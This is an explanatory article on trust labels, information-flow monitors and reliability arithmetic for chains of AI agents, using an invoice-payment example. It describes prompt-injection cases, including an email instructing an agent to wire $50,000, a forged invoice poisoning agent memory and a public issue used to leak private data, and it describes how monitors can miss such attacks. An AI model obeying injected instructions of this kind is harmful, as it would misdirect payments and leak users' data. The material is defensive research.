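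Some labels don't fit on a single ladder. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, data from a website can carry the name of the site, and neither of two unrelated sites outranks the other. The minimum then becomes the greatest lower bound, which is the highest label that is no higher than either input. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give an example in which a label lists everyone who could have written to a document. If A, B and C could have written to one document and B, C and D to another, a text based on both gets the label A, B, C and D. (They order their labels the other way up and speak of a least upper bound, but the operation is the same.)

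The drawback of these properties is that the rule ignores the length of the chain. Ten agents at 0.95 score 0.95, the same as one agent. That score is useful if the company wants to know whether anything rated below 0.95 has handled the payment, but it equals the chain's success rate only if all ten agents fail on the same invoices.

Under this rule, trust in the payment also rises only when the weakest agent improves. If the company raises trust in the checker from 0.99 to 0.999, trust in the payment stays at 0.95. If it raises trust in the matcher to 0.99, trust in the payment rises only to 0.97, because the payer is now the weakest agent.

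### Four systems for agents

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a system called FIDES. It extends a basic agent that has a single label for its whole conversation, which drops to the level of the least trusted thing the agent has read. Before a tool runs, a program outside the model compares the labels on the request with the policy for that tool, without relying on the model's judgement. FIDES avoids some of the drops by storing untrusted results in variables, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading them. For example, an agent can forward three emails to a colleague without lowering its label.

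They tested both agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. Without checks, 152 prompt injections succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either. The benchmark's automatic scoring did count three successes against FIDES, but the researchers rejected them after inspecting them by hand. In such cases, the policy had blocked the action or allowed it by design, or the attacker had changed only the wording of a text. The result of zero therefore applies to actions that the policy forbids, and a poisoned document could still produce a misleading summary. The agents ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, but the checks would block the same calls from a newer one.

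The ARM monitor, described in *Causality Laundering*, has five grades, from lowest to highest: tool descriptions, untrusted tool output, trusted tool output, the user's input and the operator's instructions. ARM keeps a graph of which data went into which tool call and gives each call the lowest grade among its ancestors. In one test, an email told the agent to wire $50,000, a formatting tool rewrote the text, and the agent tried to send the new version to the finance department. A simpler monitor allowed this because the text had appeared in the output of an earlier tool. ARM traced the text back to the email and stopped the agent from sending it.

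ARM blocked all three attacks its developer built by hand, each in under a millisecond, and the simpler monitor blocked none. One of the three depended on what an agent can infer from a refusal, so only the other two are evidence for the weakest-link rule. The test involved a single agent and did not measure how many legitimate actions ARM would block.

An agent's memory can carry a bad instruction from one task to another. *ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forged invoice with an instruction to use a certain bank account for all future payments. The agent saves this in a summary and weeks later uses it to pay the attacker. Under ClawMMU, derived memory gets the lowest authority of anything that went into it. The scale runs from Evidence, for web pages and tool results, up to Policy, for messages from the user, with levels between them for things like the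 user's preferences. The summary therefore stays at Evidence, and the agent can't take the account number from it without the owner's approval.

ClawMMU also counts the model itself as an input with the lowest authority, whereas FIDES lets a model's output keep the label of what the model has read. If the reader hallucinated an account number after reading only trusted data, FIDES could label the number trusted. ClawMMU requires the payee to trace back to a source with enough authority, and an invented number has no such source. Hu and colleagues have not yet implemented the design, so there are no measurements.

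*SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses numbered trust levels, with smaller numbers meaning more trust. Information takes the level of whoever supplied it. An agent may read less trusted information but may not act on it until a separate verifier approves. This scheme is related to the weakest-link rule, but it bases the level on the supplier rather than on the least trusted thing the supplier has read.

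| System | Grades | Security | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Two in the tests, though the design allows more | 152 successful injections against a basic agent without checks, none against FIDES with checks | Average task completion of 50%, against 84% for the basic agent without checks |
| ARM | Five | Blocked 3 of 3 attacks | Not measured |
| ClawMMU | At least three | Not measured | Not measured |
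| SAFEFLOW | Numbered, from 0 to 3 at the start of the tests | Unsafe actions fell from 56–79% of scenarios to none | Correct completions rose from 5–31% to 92–99% |

The tests of SAFEFLOW and FIDES measured different things, which may explain why SAFEFLOW seems to make agents both safer and more useful while FIDES makes them less useful. The FIDES completion rates come from tasks with no attack. Li and colleagues tested SAFEFLOW on 332 scenarios that they had designed around threats such as deceptive pop-ups, and an agent that fell for the trap also failed the task.

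It is also unclear how much SAFEFLOW's levels contributed. At the start of the tests, the user and the outside environment both had level 3, and the agent had level 2. The levels alone therefore couldn't separate the user's instructions from a malicious web page. The verifier, itself a language model, presumably did much of that sorting.

### Label creep

Suppose the reader opens the email with a trust score of 0.2 on Monday morning to look up a delivery date. Nobody restarts the reader, so the next 300 invoices also get 0.2, and the payer refuses them all. The matcher also saves a note about a supplier in the company's shared records, and the note gets 0.2. On Tuesday a purchasing agent that has never seen the email reads the note and drops to 0.2. By the end of the week most of the system is at 0.2, although the email was harmless.

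This drift towards the lowest label is called label creep. Biba warned that everything could end up at the lowest level under a version of the policy that lowers the labels of files as well as programs. An agent can't reverse the drift by reading more. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that if an action requires a higher trust label than the agent has, nothing the agent reads afterwards can unblock that action.

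The FIDES tests show how much label creep can reduce the share of tasks an agent completes. When Costa and colleagues turned on the checks for the basic agent, with no attacker present, its completion rate fell from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking, from 93.3% to 20.0% in Slack and from 75.0% to 37.0% in the office tasks. The rate did not fall for travel tasks, because the policies let many travel tools run on untrusted data as long as nothing confidential leaked.

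Hiding data in variables recovered part of the loss. With checks on, FIDES completed 52.5% of the banking tasks and 47.6% of the Slack tasks. It completed 41% of the travel tasks, fewer than the basic agent, because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger model, the travel figure rose to 68%.

In many of the remaining banking failures, the policy worked as intended. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a transaction. Reading the file lowered the trust label, so the policy blocked the transaction. Paying an invoice is a similar task, because an outside document must determine where the money goes. If the company labels all invoices untrusted and allows only trusted payments, its chain will never pay an invoice without help.

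Labels would creep more slowly if the monitor tracked only the inputs that had influenced the model. Costa and colleagues count everything in the conversation because they can't follow labels precisely through a language model. ARM counts only the data that its graph links to a tool call, so an email that the agent read and ignored doesn't have to lower that call's label. But an email that seems to have been ignored may still have influenced the model, which could have copied an account number from it into a later request.

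A monitor that sees only what goes into and out of tools can't rule this out (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*). Counting inputs narrowly therefore reduces label creep but may miss some attacks.

The company could use fresh agents for each invoice, which suits this chain because one invoice rarely depends on the last. That would have limited the effect of Monday's email to a single payment, provided that the agents didn't write to shared records. For invoices that are untrusted from the start, the company would need a controlled way to raise a label after a check. Lowering the payment threshold to 0.2 would be a worse response, because a stranger's email could then influence a payment. Asking a person to approve every blocked invoice would also be worse, because people who approve hundreds of requests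 tend to stop reading them.

### The labels at the entrance

The weakest-link rule passes labels on without any check that they are right. If a fraudster takes over a supplier's portal account and uploads a forged invoice, the company labels it trusted and the payment gets 0.95, like any other. A label that is too high can lose the company the money, and every later step will treat the mistake as correct, whereas one that is too low makes the system somewhat less useful.

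The default label therefore matters. In *Kairos* (2026), another monitor for agents, the policy must name trusted sources in advance, and everything else counts as untrusted. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed version of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted. A developer who forgets to label a new tool would give attackers a way in under FIDES, whereas the same oversight under *Kairos* would probably cause some unnecessary refusals. Narisetty and colleagues consider label assignment part of the trusted computing base and found it under-specified in every system they surveyed.

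Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes how the company is bringing FIDES into its products, with experimental support in GitHub Copilot CLI (a coding agent) and the Microsoft Agent Framework. Files and issues from public GitHub repositories are labeled "untrusted", and those from private repositories are labeled "trusted". This takes little effort and stops an attack that researchers have demonstrated, in which a stranger used a public issue to instruct an agent to publish private data. But if an employee copies text from a public issue into a private repository, the agent will treat the copy as trusted.

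Costa and colleagues got the zero in the FIDES tests using labels that covered every attack by design, since they labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. That was a reasonable way to test the enforcement, but a company has no list of future attacks to base its labels on. Narisetty and colleagues add that researchers have tested systems of this kind mostly against attacks that existed before the defence did. Someone who knew how the company assigns its labels could target a source it trusts.

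A label can also turn out to be wrong after other data have inherited it. ClawMMU is designed to handle this by giving each stored item a counter that goes up when the owner revokes the item. Any data derived from the item carry a copy of the old count, so the system can detect the mismatch when an agent next retrieves those data, even from an old backup. Without a link like this, the company could mark an invoice as forged and still pay the fraudster based on a summary that the agent wrote the week before.

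## How does a reliability calculation work in a chain of agents?

The weakest-link rule gives a chain of ten agents, each rated 0.95, the same score as a single agent rated 0.95. To find out how many payments will go wrong, the company has to count every agent's failures. Engineers have done this for machines since the Second World War. According to NAVSEA, the US Navy's ship engineering command, the team behind the German V-1 missile developed what was probably the first reliability model. The model multiplies the survival probabilities of all the parts, and some engineers call this formula Lusser's law, after the reliability pioneer Robert Lusser.

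### Failure rates and MTBF

The reliability function, R(t), is the probability that a unit is still working at time t. The failure rate, or hazard rate, is the rate at which surviving units are failing at a given moment. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, compares the failure rate to a speedometer reading, which can change in the next instant.

If the failure rate is a constant λ, reliability falls exponentially and the average time to failure is 1/λ:

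R(t) = e^(−λt)

A machine with a constant failure rate of 0.01 per hour runs for 100 hours on average before it fails, but its chance of lasting that long is only e^(−1), or about 37%.

The failure rate of most manufactured products starts high as factory defects show up, stays roughly level for years, and rises again as parts wear out. Engineers use the constant-rate model for the level period.

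Mean time between failures (MTBF) applies to things that people repair and put back into use. Electropedia's *mean operating time between failures* (2015), an entry in the international electrical vocabulary, defines it as the expected operating time from one failure to the next. Electropedia's *mean operating time to first failure* (2015) covers only the operating time before the first failure. The two are equal if the failure rate is constant and every repair leaves the system as good as new.

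Agents don't always meet the second condition. A freshly started reader might handle 50 invoices on average before its first error. If that error stays in its memory and misleads it, the next might come after 20 more. A trial that restarts the reader after each error would give an average of 50, which is too high for a reader that runs all week without restarting.

### Parts in series

A series system works only if every part works. "Series" describes what the result depends on, not the order of the work, so two agents that run at the same time are still in series if the payment depends on both.

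NIST's series model assumes that the parts fail independently of one another, at least until the first failure, and that the first failure brings down the whole system. Out of 1,000 invoices, the reader gets 980 right. If its errors have no connection with the matcher's, the matcher succeeds on 95% of those 980, which leaves 931. The checker handles 99% of these correctly, leaving about 922, and the payer 97% of those, leaving 894. In general:

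R(chain) = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

With constant failure rates, each factor is e^(−λt) with its own λ, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents:

R(chain) = e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)t)

This is the formula for a single part whose failure rate is the sum of all the rates. The average time to failure is therefore 1/(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ), which Auburn University's *INSY 7380 Reference* includes as an exercise. Reliabilities multiply and rates add even when the rates change over time, but this formula for the average requires constant rates.

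The model gives the checker no credit for catching other agents' mistakes. It treats the checker as one more part that can fail.

### The invoice chain

| | Success probability | Expected failures in 1,000 invoices | Average invoices per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 0.98 | 20 | 50 |
| Matcher | 0.95 | 50 | 20 |
| Checker | 0.99 | 10 | 100 |
| Payer | 0.97 | 30 | 33 |
| Whole chain | 0.894 | 106 | 9.4 |

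The chain's chance of getting ten invoices in a row right is 0.894^10, or 33%.

Adding the four agents' failures gives 110 instead of 106, because the sum counts an invoice twice if two agents mishandle it. This shortcut is good enough when failures are rare, but for ten agents with a reliability of 0.95 each, it gives 500 failures in 1,000 invoices instead of 401.

The constant failure rate that corresponds exactly to a success probability is the probability's natural logarithm without the minus sign. The four rates are then 0.0202, 0.0513, 0.0101 and 0.0305 per invoice, which add up to 0.112 and give an MTBF of 8.9 invoices. The table has 9.4 because it counts the whole failed invoice, while the formula counts only up to the moment of failure, on average about halfway through.

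The calculation also shows how much a better agent helps the whole chain. Improving the matcher from 0.95 to 0.99 raises the chain's reliability to 0.932 and prevents about 38 failures per 1,000 invoices. Improving the checker from 0.99 to 0.999 prevents about 8, but would not change the weakest-link score.

These results depend on the accuracy of the four estimates. If each came from 100 test invoices, sampling error alone would leave a 95% range for the chain of roughly 0.84 to 0.95, or from one failure in 6 invoices to one in 20. With 1,000 test invoices per agent, the range narrows to about 0.875 to 0.913. NIST points out that precision depends mainly on the number of failures in a test, so 5 failures in 10 trials give more information than 2 in 1,000. Because a very good agent rarely fails, measuring its reliability takes a long time.

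### The effect of length

| Agents in the chain | Chain success with each agent at 0.95 | Chain success with each agent at 0.99 | Value each agent needs for a chain at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.987 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.995 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.997 |

An error rate that seems acceptable in one agent can make a long chain unreliable. For a chain of twenty agents to be as reliable as a single agent at 0.95, each agent can fail on only about one invoice in 390. The same arithmetic applies to a single agent whose task is a series of steps that must all go right.

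### Counting tasks and defining failure

An agent doesn't wear out while idle, so hours are a poor measure of its working life. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, a drilling industry glossary entry that quotes international standards, describes this kind of failure as a "failure due to demand", whose probability depends on the demand and not on elapsed time. One example is a relay that breaks after a certain number of switching operations. For the company, each invoice is a demand, so at 200 invoices a day it should expect about 21 failures a day.

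Counting in tasks also avoids confusion about whether to include repair time. The definition in the IADC Lexicon's *Mean Time Between Failures* entry includes it, while Electropedia's covers only operating time. A two-day outage would change the first figure but not the second, nor the number of invoices per failure.

However, an agent's reliability depends on which invoices it receives. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) calculates the reliability of a pipeline of agents from its operational profile, meaning the mix of demands it receives in use. For example, the reader succeeds on 99.5% of clean invoices and 84.5% of blurred ones, so it averages 0.98 when one invoice in ten is blurred and 0.95 when three in ten are. That change in the mix lowers the chain's reliability from 0.894 to 0.867, although no agent has changed. The method also uses a range for each agent's failure probability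 instead of a single number, which produces a range for the whole system. An engineer can trace how much of that range's width comes from limited evidence about the agents and how much from uncertainty about the mix.

NIST leaves the definition of a failure to the engineer and the customer. The company would benefit from using two definitions. When the matcher reports that it can't find the purchase order, a clerk loses a few minutes, while a wrong payment may cost thousands of dollars. If 80 of the 106 failures are stops like this and 26 are wrong payments, the chain fails in some way once every 9.4 invoices but makes a wrong payment only once every 38.

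A score that gives credit for partial success isn't a success probability. A reader that always gets four fields out of five right scores 0.8 on average but never produces a fully correct invoice. The score is useful for comparing readers, but multiplying it by the other agents' values would give a meaningless number.

Silent failures make the MTBF look longer than it is. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied a personal assistant system that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and had 4,286 unit tests. Its silent failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. If the company notices only 60 of its 106 failures, it will calculate an MTBF of about 17 invoices instead of 9.4.

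Wu found that the longest-lasting failures were in the connections between components, where no test ran. A calculation that includes only the four agents leaves those connections out. If each of the three handoffs in the invoice chain works 99.5% of the time, including them lowers the chain's reliability from 0.894 to 0.881.

### Does the failure rate stay constant?

The 0.894 figure requires only that each agent's success probability stays the same from one invoice to the next. The failure rate can vary within an invoice. A constant rate within a task matters when the company wants to use results on shorter tasks to predict performance on longer ones.

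In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) suggested that an agent has a fixed chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task, so doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent that completes 80% of 15-minute tasks would complete 64% of 30-minute tasks and 41% of one-hour tasks. Ord used data from METR, a research organisation that had tested agents on 170 tasks and recorded how long people needed for them.

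Under this model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which is close given the noise. The model also implies that an agent reaches 99% success only on tasks about one seventieth as long as those it completes half the time.

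Ord has since abandoned the constant rate for the view that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on" (quoted in Zhao 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). This view draws on fits of a Weibull curve, which replaces λt in the exponent with (t/s)^k, where s sets the time scale. The failure rate falls during a task if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models.

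Zhao shows that these curves can't establish whether the failure rate falls during a task, because mixing easy and hard tasks can produce an apparent decline. If half of an agent's tasks had a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half 100 minutes, with a constant failure rate within each task, the agent would complete 72% of 10-minute tasks and 56% of 20-minute tasks. A single constant rate for all tasks would give only 51% at 20 minutes (72% squared), so the failure rate would seem to fall even though it is constant within each task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao also proves that a rising rate within each task could produce the same curves, and cites another analysis of METR's data that corrected for differences between tasks and found rising rates.

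Zhao also tested whether the first steps of a task get harder when the task is longer. In four experiments with two open models, doubling the number of steps lowered average accuracy on the steps the two versions shared. Much of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt. The task was artificial, but the result is a reason not to assume that an agent's accuracy on five-line invoices will hold even for the first five lines of a fifty-line invoice.

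### Reliability over long tasks

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) measured how agents' success changes with task length. They gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They grouped the tasks by how long a person would need: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and more than 2 hours. Each model tried each task three times in each of two setups, one of which added a scratchpad for notes. The study covers 23,392 runs.

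The table shows what percentage of runs without the scratchpad fully succeeded, with 95% intervals. The last column shows the percentage expected for long tasks if the failure rate were constant, based on the model's result on short tasks and the researchers' assumption that long tasks are about four times as long.

| Model | Short | Medium | Long | Very long | Prediction for long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
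| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9 ± 5.1 | 92.9 ± 4.5 | 84.8 ± 7.1 | 79.8 ± 7.6 | 74.5 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9 ± 4.0 | 89.9 ± 5.6 | 78.8 ± 8.6 | 66.7 ± 9.1 | 81.1 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7 ± 8.1 | 52.5 ± 10.1 | 62.6 ± 9.1 | 55.6 ± 10.1 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8 ± 8.6 | 47.5 ± 9.1 | 22.2 ± 7.6 | 34.3 ± 9.1 | 33.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5 ± 10.1 | 12.1 ± 6.6 | 12.1 ± 6.6 | 8.1 ± 5.1 | 8.2 |
| Mean of all ten models | 76.3 | 59.8 | 50.5 | 52.1 | |

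Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability falls faster than a constant rate would predict, citing Qwen3 30B on long tasks (22% against a predicted 33%) and Mistral Nemo on medium ones (12% against 29%). Both comparisons are correct but not typical. If we extend the long-task calculation to all ten models, eight do at least as well as predicted, and GLM-4.5 Air's shortfall is within the margin of error. On medium tasks, six of the ten fall short, some only slightly.

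So predictions from a constant failure rate are wrong in both directions. The mean success rate rose slightly from long to very long tasks, which a fixed failure rate per minute could not produce. This is partly because the time a person needs for a task is a poor measure of the work an agent must do. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of similar length needed 15 to 25.

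Scores fell much more on longer tasks in some kinds of work than in others. The ten models' average score, which gives partial credit for completed subtasks, fell from 0.90 on short software tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, and from 0.80 to 0.63 in web research. In document processing, the closest of the three to handling invoices, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

Runs also failed earlier on longer tasks. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before the first subtask was complete rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones, and DeepSeek V3's rose from 2% to 11%. This resembles Zhao's result, although the first subtask of a long task may be harder. Some runs broke down later, when the agent switched between tools in no sensible order. The researchers' detector flagged this in 19% of DeepSeek V3's very long runs, but they have not yet checked the detector against runs labelled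 by hand.

Khanal and colleagues also compared how much outcomes varied on longer and shorter tasks. The variance more than doubled for the four best models and changed little or shrank for the others. They treat a large increase as a sign of capability and advise companies to look for it. But the increase gives little information beyond the success rates, because the variance of a pass-or-fail result with success probability p is p(1 − p), which is small when nearly every run succeeds or nearly every run fails. MiniMax M2.5's success rate fell from 93.9% on short and medium tasks to 83.2% on longer ones. That drop alone would multiply the variance by about 2.4, and the measured variance grew by a factor of 2.6.

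Their advice to split long tasks into shorter ones also needs correcting. They estimate that splitting would raise DeepSeek V3's success on very long tasks from 79.8% to its short-task rate of 92.9%. But the segments of a split task form a series system, which means they must all succeed. If each of four segments has a 92.9% chance of success, all four succeed only 74% of the time, which is worse than leaving the task whole. Splitting into that many segments helps only if something detects and reruns the failed ones.

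The models are no longer new, so their success rates are probably out of date, but the change in ranking is still instructive. GLM-4.5 Air came first on short tasks and fourth on very long ones, so a company that chose its agent using short tests could pick the wrong one for long tasks.

### Agent runs as a Markov chain

Multiplying reliabilities works on the assumption that work moves forward through a fixed series of steps, but real agents go back, retry and sometimes recover. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) models this with an absorbing Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the others. An agent moves between working states, such as planning, calling a tool and retrying, until it reaches success or failure, the two states it can't leave.

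For example, the reader could have two working states. From "reading", it succeeds on the next step with probability 0.90, fails with probability 0.01 and moves to "retrying" with probability 0.09. From "retrying", it succeeds with probability 0.60, fails with probability 0.10 and goes back to "reading" with probability 0.30. It succeeds within one step 90% of the time, within two steps 95.4% and within three 97.8%. If we call the chance of eventual success S, then:

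S = 0.90 + 0.09 × (0.60 + 0.30 × S)

The solution is about 0.98, the reader's usual value. For any number of states, the general formula is:

chance of eventual success = s(I − Q)⁻¹r

Here s marks the starting state, Q is the table of probabilities of moving between working states, I is the identity matrix, and r lists the probability of moving directly to success from each working state. The invoice chain is a simple case with no loops and four working states, each of which can lead directly to failure. The formula gives the same 0.894 as before.

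The researchers' program, TraceToChain, estimates these probabilities from logs. It groups similar steps into states and counts the moves between them, adding one to each count so that a move missing from the logs doesn't get a probability of zero. It then runs two tests. The first compares the predicted and actual number of steps to success. The second checks whether the next move depends only on the current state or also on the one before. If the model fails either test, the user should not rely on it. The second test is needed because, on 15 sets of artificial logs in which the next move also depended on earlier states, the first test rejected none and the second rejected all 15.

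For the main evaluation, they generated 400 artificial runs for each of seven agent designs, fitted the model to half of the runs and compared its predictions with the other half. For each design, they took the largest gap between predicted and observed success at any number of steps. The median of these seven gaps was 0.048, and the largest was 0.053. All seven designs passed the test on the number of steps to success. An error of 0.053 would still matter to the company, because it is roughly the difference between a chain that fails on one invoice in nine and one that fails on one in six.

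Individual probabilities of moving between states were much less certain. Their 95% intervals were typically about 0.11 wide when calculated from a statistical formula and 0.10 wide when calculated by repeatedly resampling the runs, and the widest was 0.34. Rare states were the hardest to measure. For an agent design called ReAct, the estimated chance of succeeding directly from the "retry" state was 0.034, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.092.

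The runs came from a Markov chain, so the evaluation shows that the program can recover such a chain from noisy logs. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show real agents behave like one. An agent that gets more confused as its context fills up would break the Markov assumption, because its chance of failing would depend on how long it had been running as well as on its current state.

The failure rate was not constant even in these artificial runs. In a design called Reflexion, the estimated chance of failing on the next step was 0.027 from the "plan" state and 0.064 from the "tool call" state, so the overall rate depends on what the agent is doing. The researchers derive an exponential curve like the one behind MTBF, but only for an agent with a single working state and very rare failures. The curve also describes the time to success rather than failure, so it can't be used to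 calculate an MTBF. Counting tasks does give an MTBF. The researchers' hypothetical refund agent completes 72% of its tasks. If that rate is stable from task to task, the agent fails about once every 3.6 tasks, even if its failure rate varies within each task.

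## Do agents in a chain fail independently?

The product of the four success probabilities, 0.894, is the invoice chain's success probability only if the agents fail independently, meaning that one agent's failure on an invoice makes another's neither more nor less likely. The weakest-link rule gives 0.95. How close the chain's actual success probability is to either figure depends on whether the agents tend to fail on the same invoices.

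Suppose the chain handles 1,000 invoices, and a payment is correct only when all four agents succeed. The reader fails on 20 invoices, the matcher on 50, the checker on 10 and the payer on 30. If these failures overlap as much as possible, the 50 invoices the matcher fails on include all those the other agents fail on, and 950 payments are correct. If no two agents fail on the same invoice, the failures add up to 110, and 890 payments are correct. Any other pattern of failures gives between 890 and 950 correct payments.

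### The Fréchet bounds

The mathematician Maurice Fréchet derived the general form of this range in 1935. For *n* agents with success probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ chain success ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

The four values in the invoice chain add up to 3.89, and subtracting 3 gives the lower bound of 0.89. The upper bound is the lowest of the four values, 0.95. Both bounds hold however the failures are related. Narrowing them requires knowing something about that relationship, because each bound is the exact value under some pattern of failures.

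| Chain | No overlap between failures | Independent failures | Greatest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice chain | 0.89 | 0.894 | 0.95 |
| 4 agents at 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 10 agents at 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 20 agents at 0.95 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.95 |

In a short chain of good agents, assuming independence gives a figure close to the lower bound, because rare failures seldom coincide by chance. The product for the invoice chain can therefore be at most 0.004 too high, but as much as 0.056 too low. In a long chain, the assumption about how failures overlap can matter more than the agents' exact values.

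One reason failures overlap is that some invoices are harder than others. One invoice in ten is blurred, and the reader succeeds on 99.5% of clean invoices but 84.5% of blurred ones. Suppose blurring also lowers the matcher's success rate from 97% to 77% and the checker's from 99.5% to 94.5%. Their average success rates are still 0.95 and 0.99. If the agents' errors are otherwise unrelated, the chain's success rate is 0.898 instead of 0.894. That is only four fewer failures per 1,000 invoices, so shared difficulty of this kind leaves the chain's success rate far below 0.95.

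A common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several components fail together, has a stronger effect. Suppose ten agents rated 0.95 all run on the same model, and a flaw in the model makes all ten fail on 2% of invoices. If their remaining failures are independent, the chain succeeds 72% of the time, compared with 60% if all failures were independent. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls this danger "monoculture collapse" and also warns of conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of judging for themselves.

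A shared flaw improves the result here because the comparison holds each agent's own failure rate fixed, so the flaw only moves failures onto the same invoices. When several agents fail on one invoice, the company loses only one payment. Adding a new flaw to otherwise unchanged agents would make the chain worse.

### Why a cautious rule becomes lenient

The weakest-link rule gives the upper bound, 0.95. Read as a probability, this is the highest possible figure for a chain that needs every agent to succeed. It is correct only if the matcher also fails on every invoice that the reader, the checker or the payer fails on.

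This matters if the company sets a threshold. When it required at least 0.9 for a payment, the normal invoice passed with 0.95. But if the company chose 0.9 so that at least nine payments in ten would be correct, the chain misses that target if its agents fail independently.

Yet security engineers regard the rule as cautious, and many users find it far too strict. It assumes that anything an agent has read may have corrupted the output, so a single email from a stranger lowers the trust value of everything downstream. But the rule counts only the worst source, so it isn't cautious about the combined risk from several doubtful ones.

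The objection does not apply if the values are only ranks. When FIDES labels a payment request "untrusted", or Shkolnikov's system puts a web page on the lowest of its four levels, neither value is a success rate, so neither can exaggerate one. The label means that something from a poor source may have influenced the request, which remains true however many better sources contributed. The mistake is to put tested success rates into the rule and read the result as another success rate.

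If the company wants a single probability and knows nothing about how its agents' failures overlap, the safe choice is the lower bound, which is 1 minus the sum of the failure rates. For the invoice chain, this is only slightly lower than the result of multiplying the agents' success rates. For twenty agents at 0.95, the bound is zero, which gives the company no information about how reliable the chain is.

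### When the bounds do not apply

The bounds require that the chain succeeds only when every agent does, and that each agent's value describes how it performs in that chain. Real chains can break either condition.

A later agent may repair an earlier agent's error. If the reader turns $1,450 into $14,500, the matcher may find an order for $1,450 and restore the correct amount. If later agents repaired 70 of the 106 invoices in 1,000 that would fail if the agents failed independently, the chain would succeed on 964 in 1,000, more often than its weakest agent.

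Some errors are harmless. The matcher may pick the wrong one of two identical orders from the same supplier, but the right sum still goes to the right account. If half of the matcher's 50 errors are harmless, the company could count only the harmful ones and rate the matcher at 0.975. The upper bound would then be 0.97, the payer's value.

Poor input can push a chain's success rate below the lower bound calculated from test results. Suppose the company tested the matcher on tidy records typed by a clerk. The reader gets the amounts right but abbreviates suppliers' names, and the matcher succeeds on only 90% of the reader's records. If the other three agents are unchanged and failures are independent, the chain succeeds 84.7% of the time, below the calculated bound of 89%. The inequality still holds, but the matcher's value should have been 0.90, its success rate with this reader, instead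 of 0.95.

Conditional success rates avoid the problem. They give the chance that an agent succeeds when all the agents before it have succeeded:

chain success = P(reader right) × P(matcher right, if the reader is right) × P(checker right, if both are right) × P(payer right, if all three are right)

This product is exact whether or not failures are independent, provided that the payment needs every agent to succeed. If the reader gets the amount wrong and nobody repairs it, the payment fails whether or not the matcher also makes an error. The losses that separate tests miss therefore come from output that is good enough to count as a success but makes the next agent more likely to fail.

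To measure these rates, the company should test each agent on the real output of the one before it. It could also run invoices through the whole chain and count correct payments. This requires no assumption about independence, but the company wouldn't learn which agent to improve.

### Do errors grow or shrink along a chain?

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) studied what language models do with one another's errors. The study ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics such as photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 70B. In each chain, the first agent answered a prompt. Each later agent received the same prompt and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own answer. The chains produced 1,250 answers in total.

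The researchers split every answer into factual claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more hallucination. One part of the score depends on how closely the claim resembles verified facts and known patterns of hallucination. The other part comes from a language model that judges whether the claim has support. An answer's hallucination score is the average over all its claims, so a score of 0.27 doesn't mean that 27% of the claims are false. The researchers measured factual accuracy separately.

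| | Hallucination score, first agent | Hallucination score, last agent | Factual accuracy, first agent | Factual accuracy, last agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 0.413 | 0.345 | 0.795 | 0.790 |
| Three agents | 0.422 | 0.272 | 0.789 | 0.769 |

The hallucination score fell along the chain, and further with three agents. Accuracy also fell slightly. To find out why, Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected the claim in 35% of cases, weakened a hallucination in 19%, left one unchanged in 21% and made one worse in 7%. It deleted the claim in another 11%, and in 4% it overcorrected, spoiling or removing a true claim. So part of the fall in the hallucination score came from agents saying less. Leaving out information may be acceptable in an essay about black holes, but a missing account number prevents a payment from going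 ahead.

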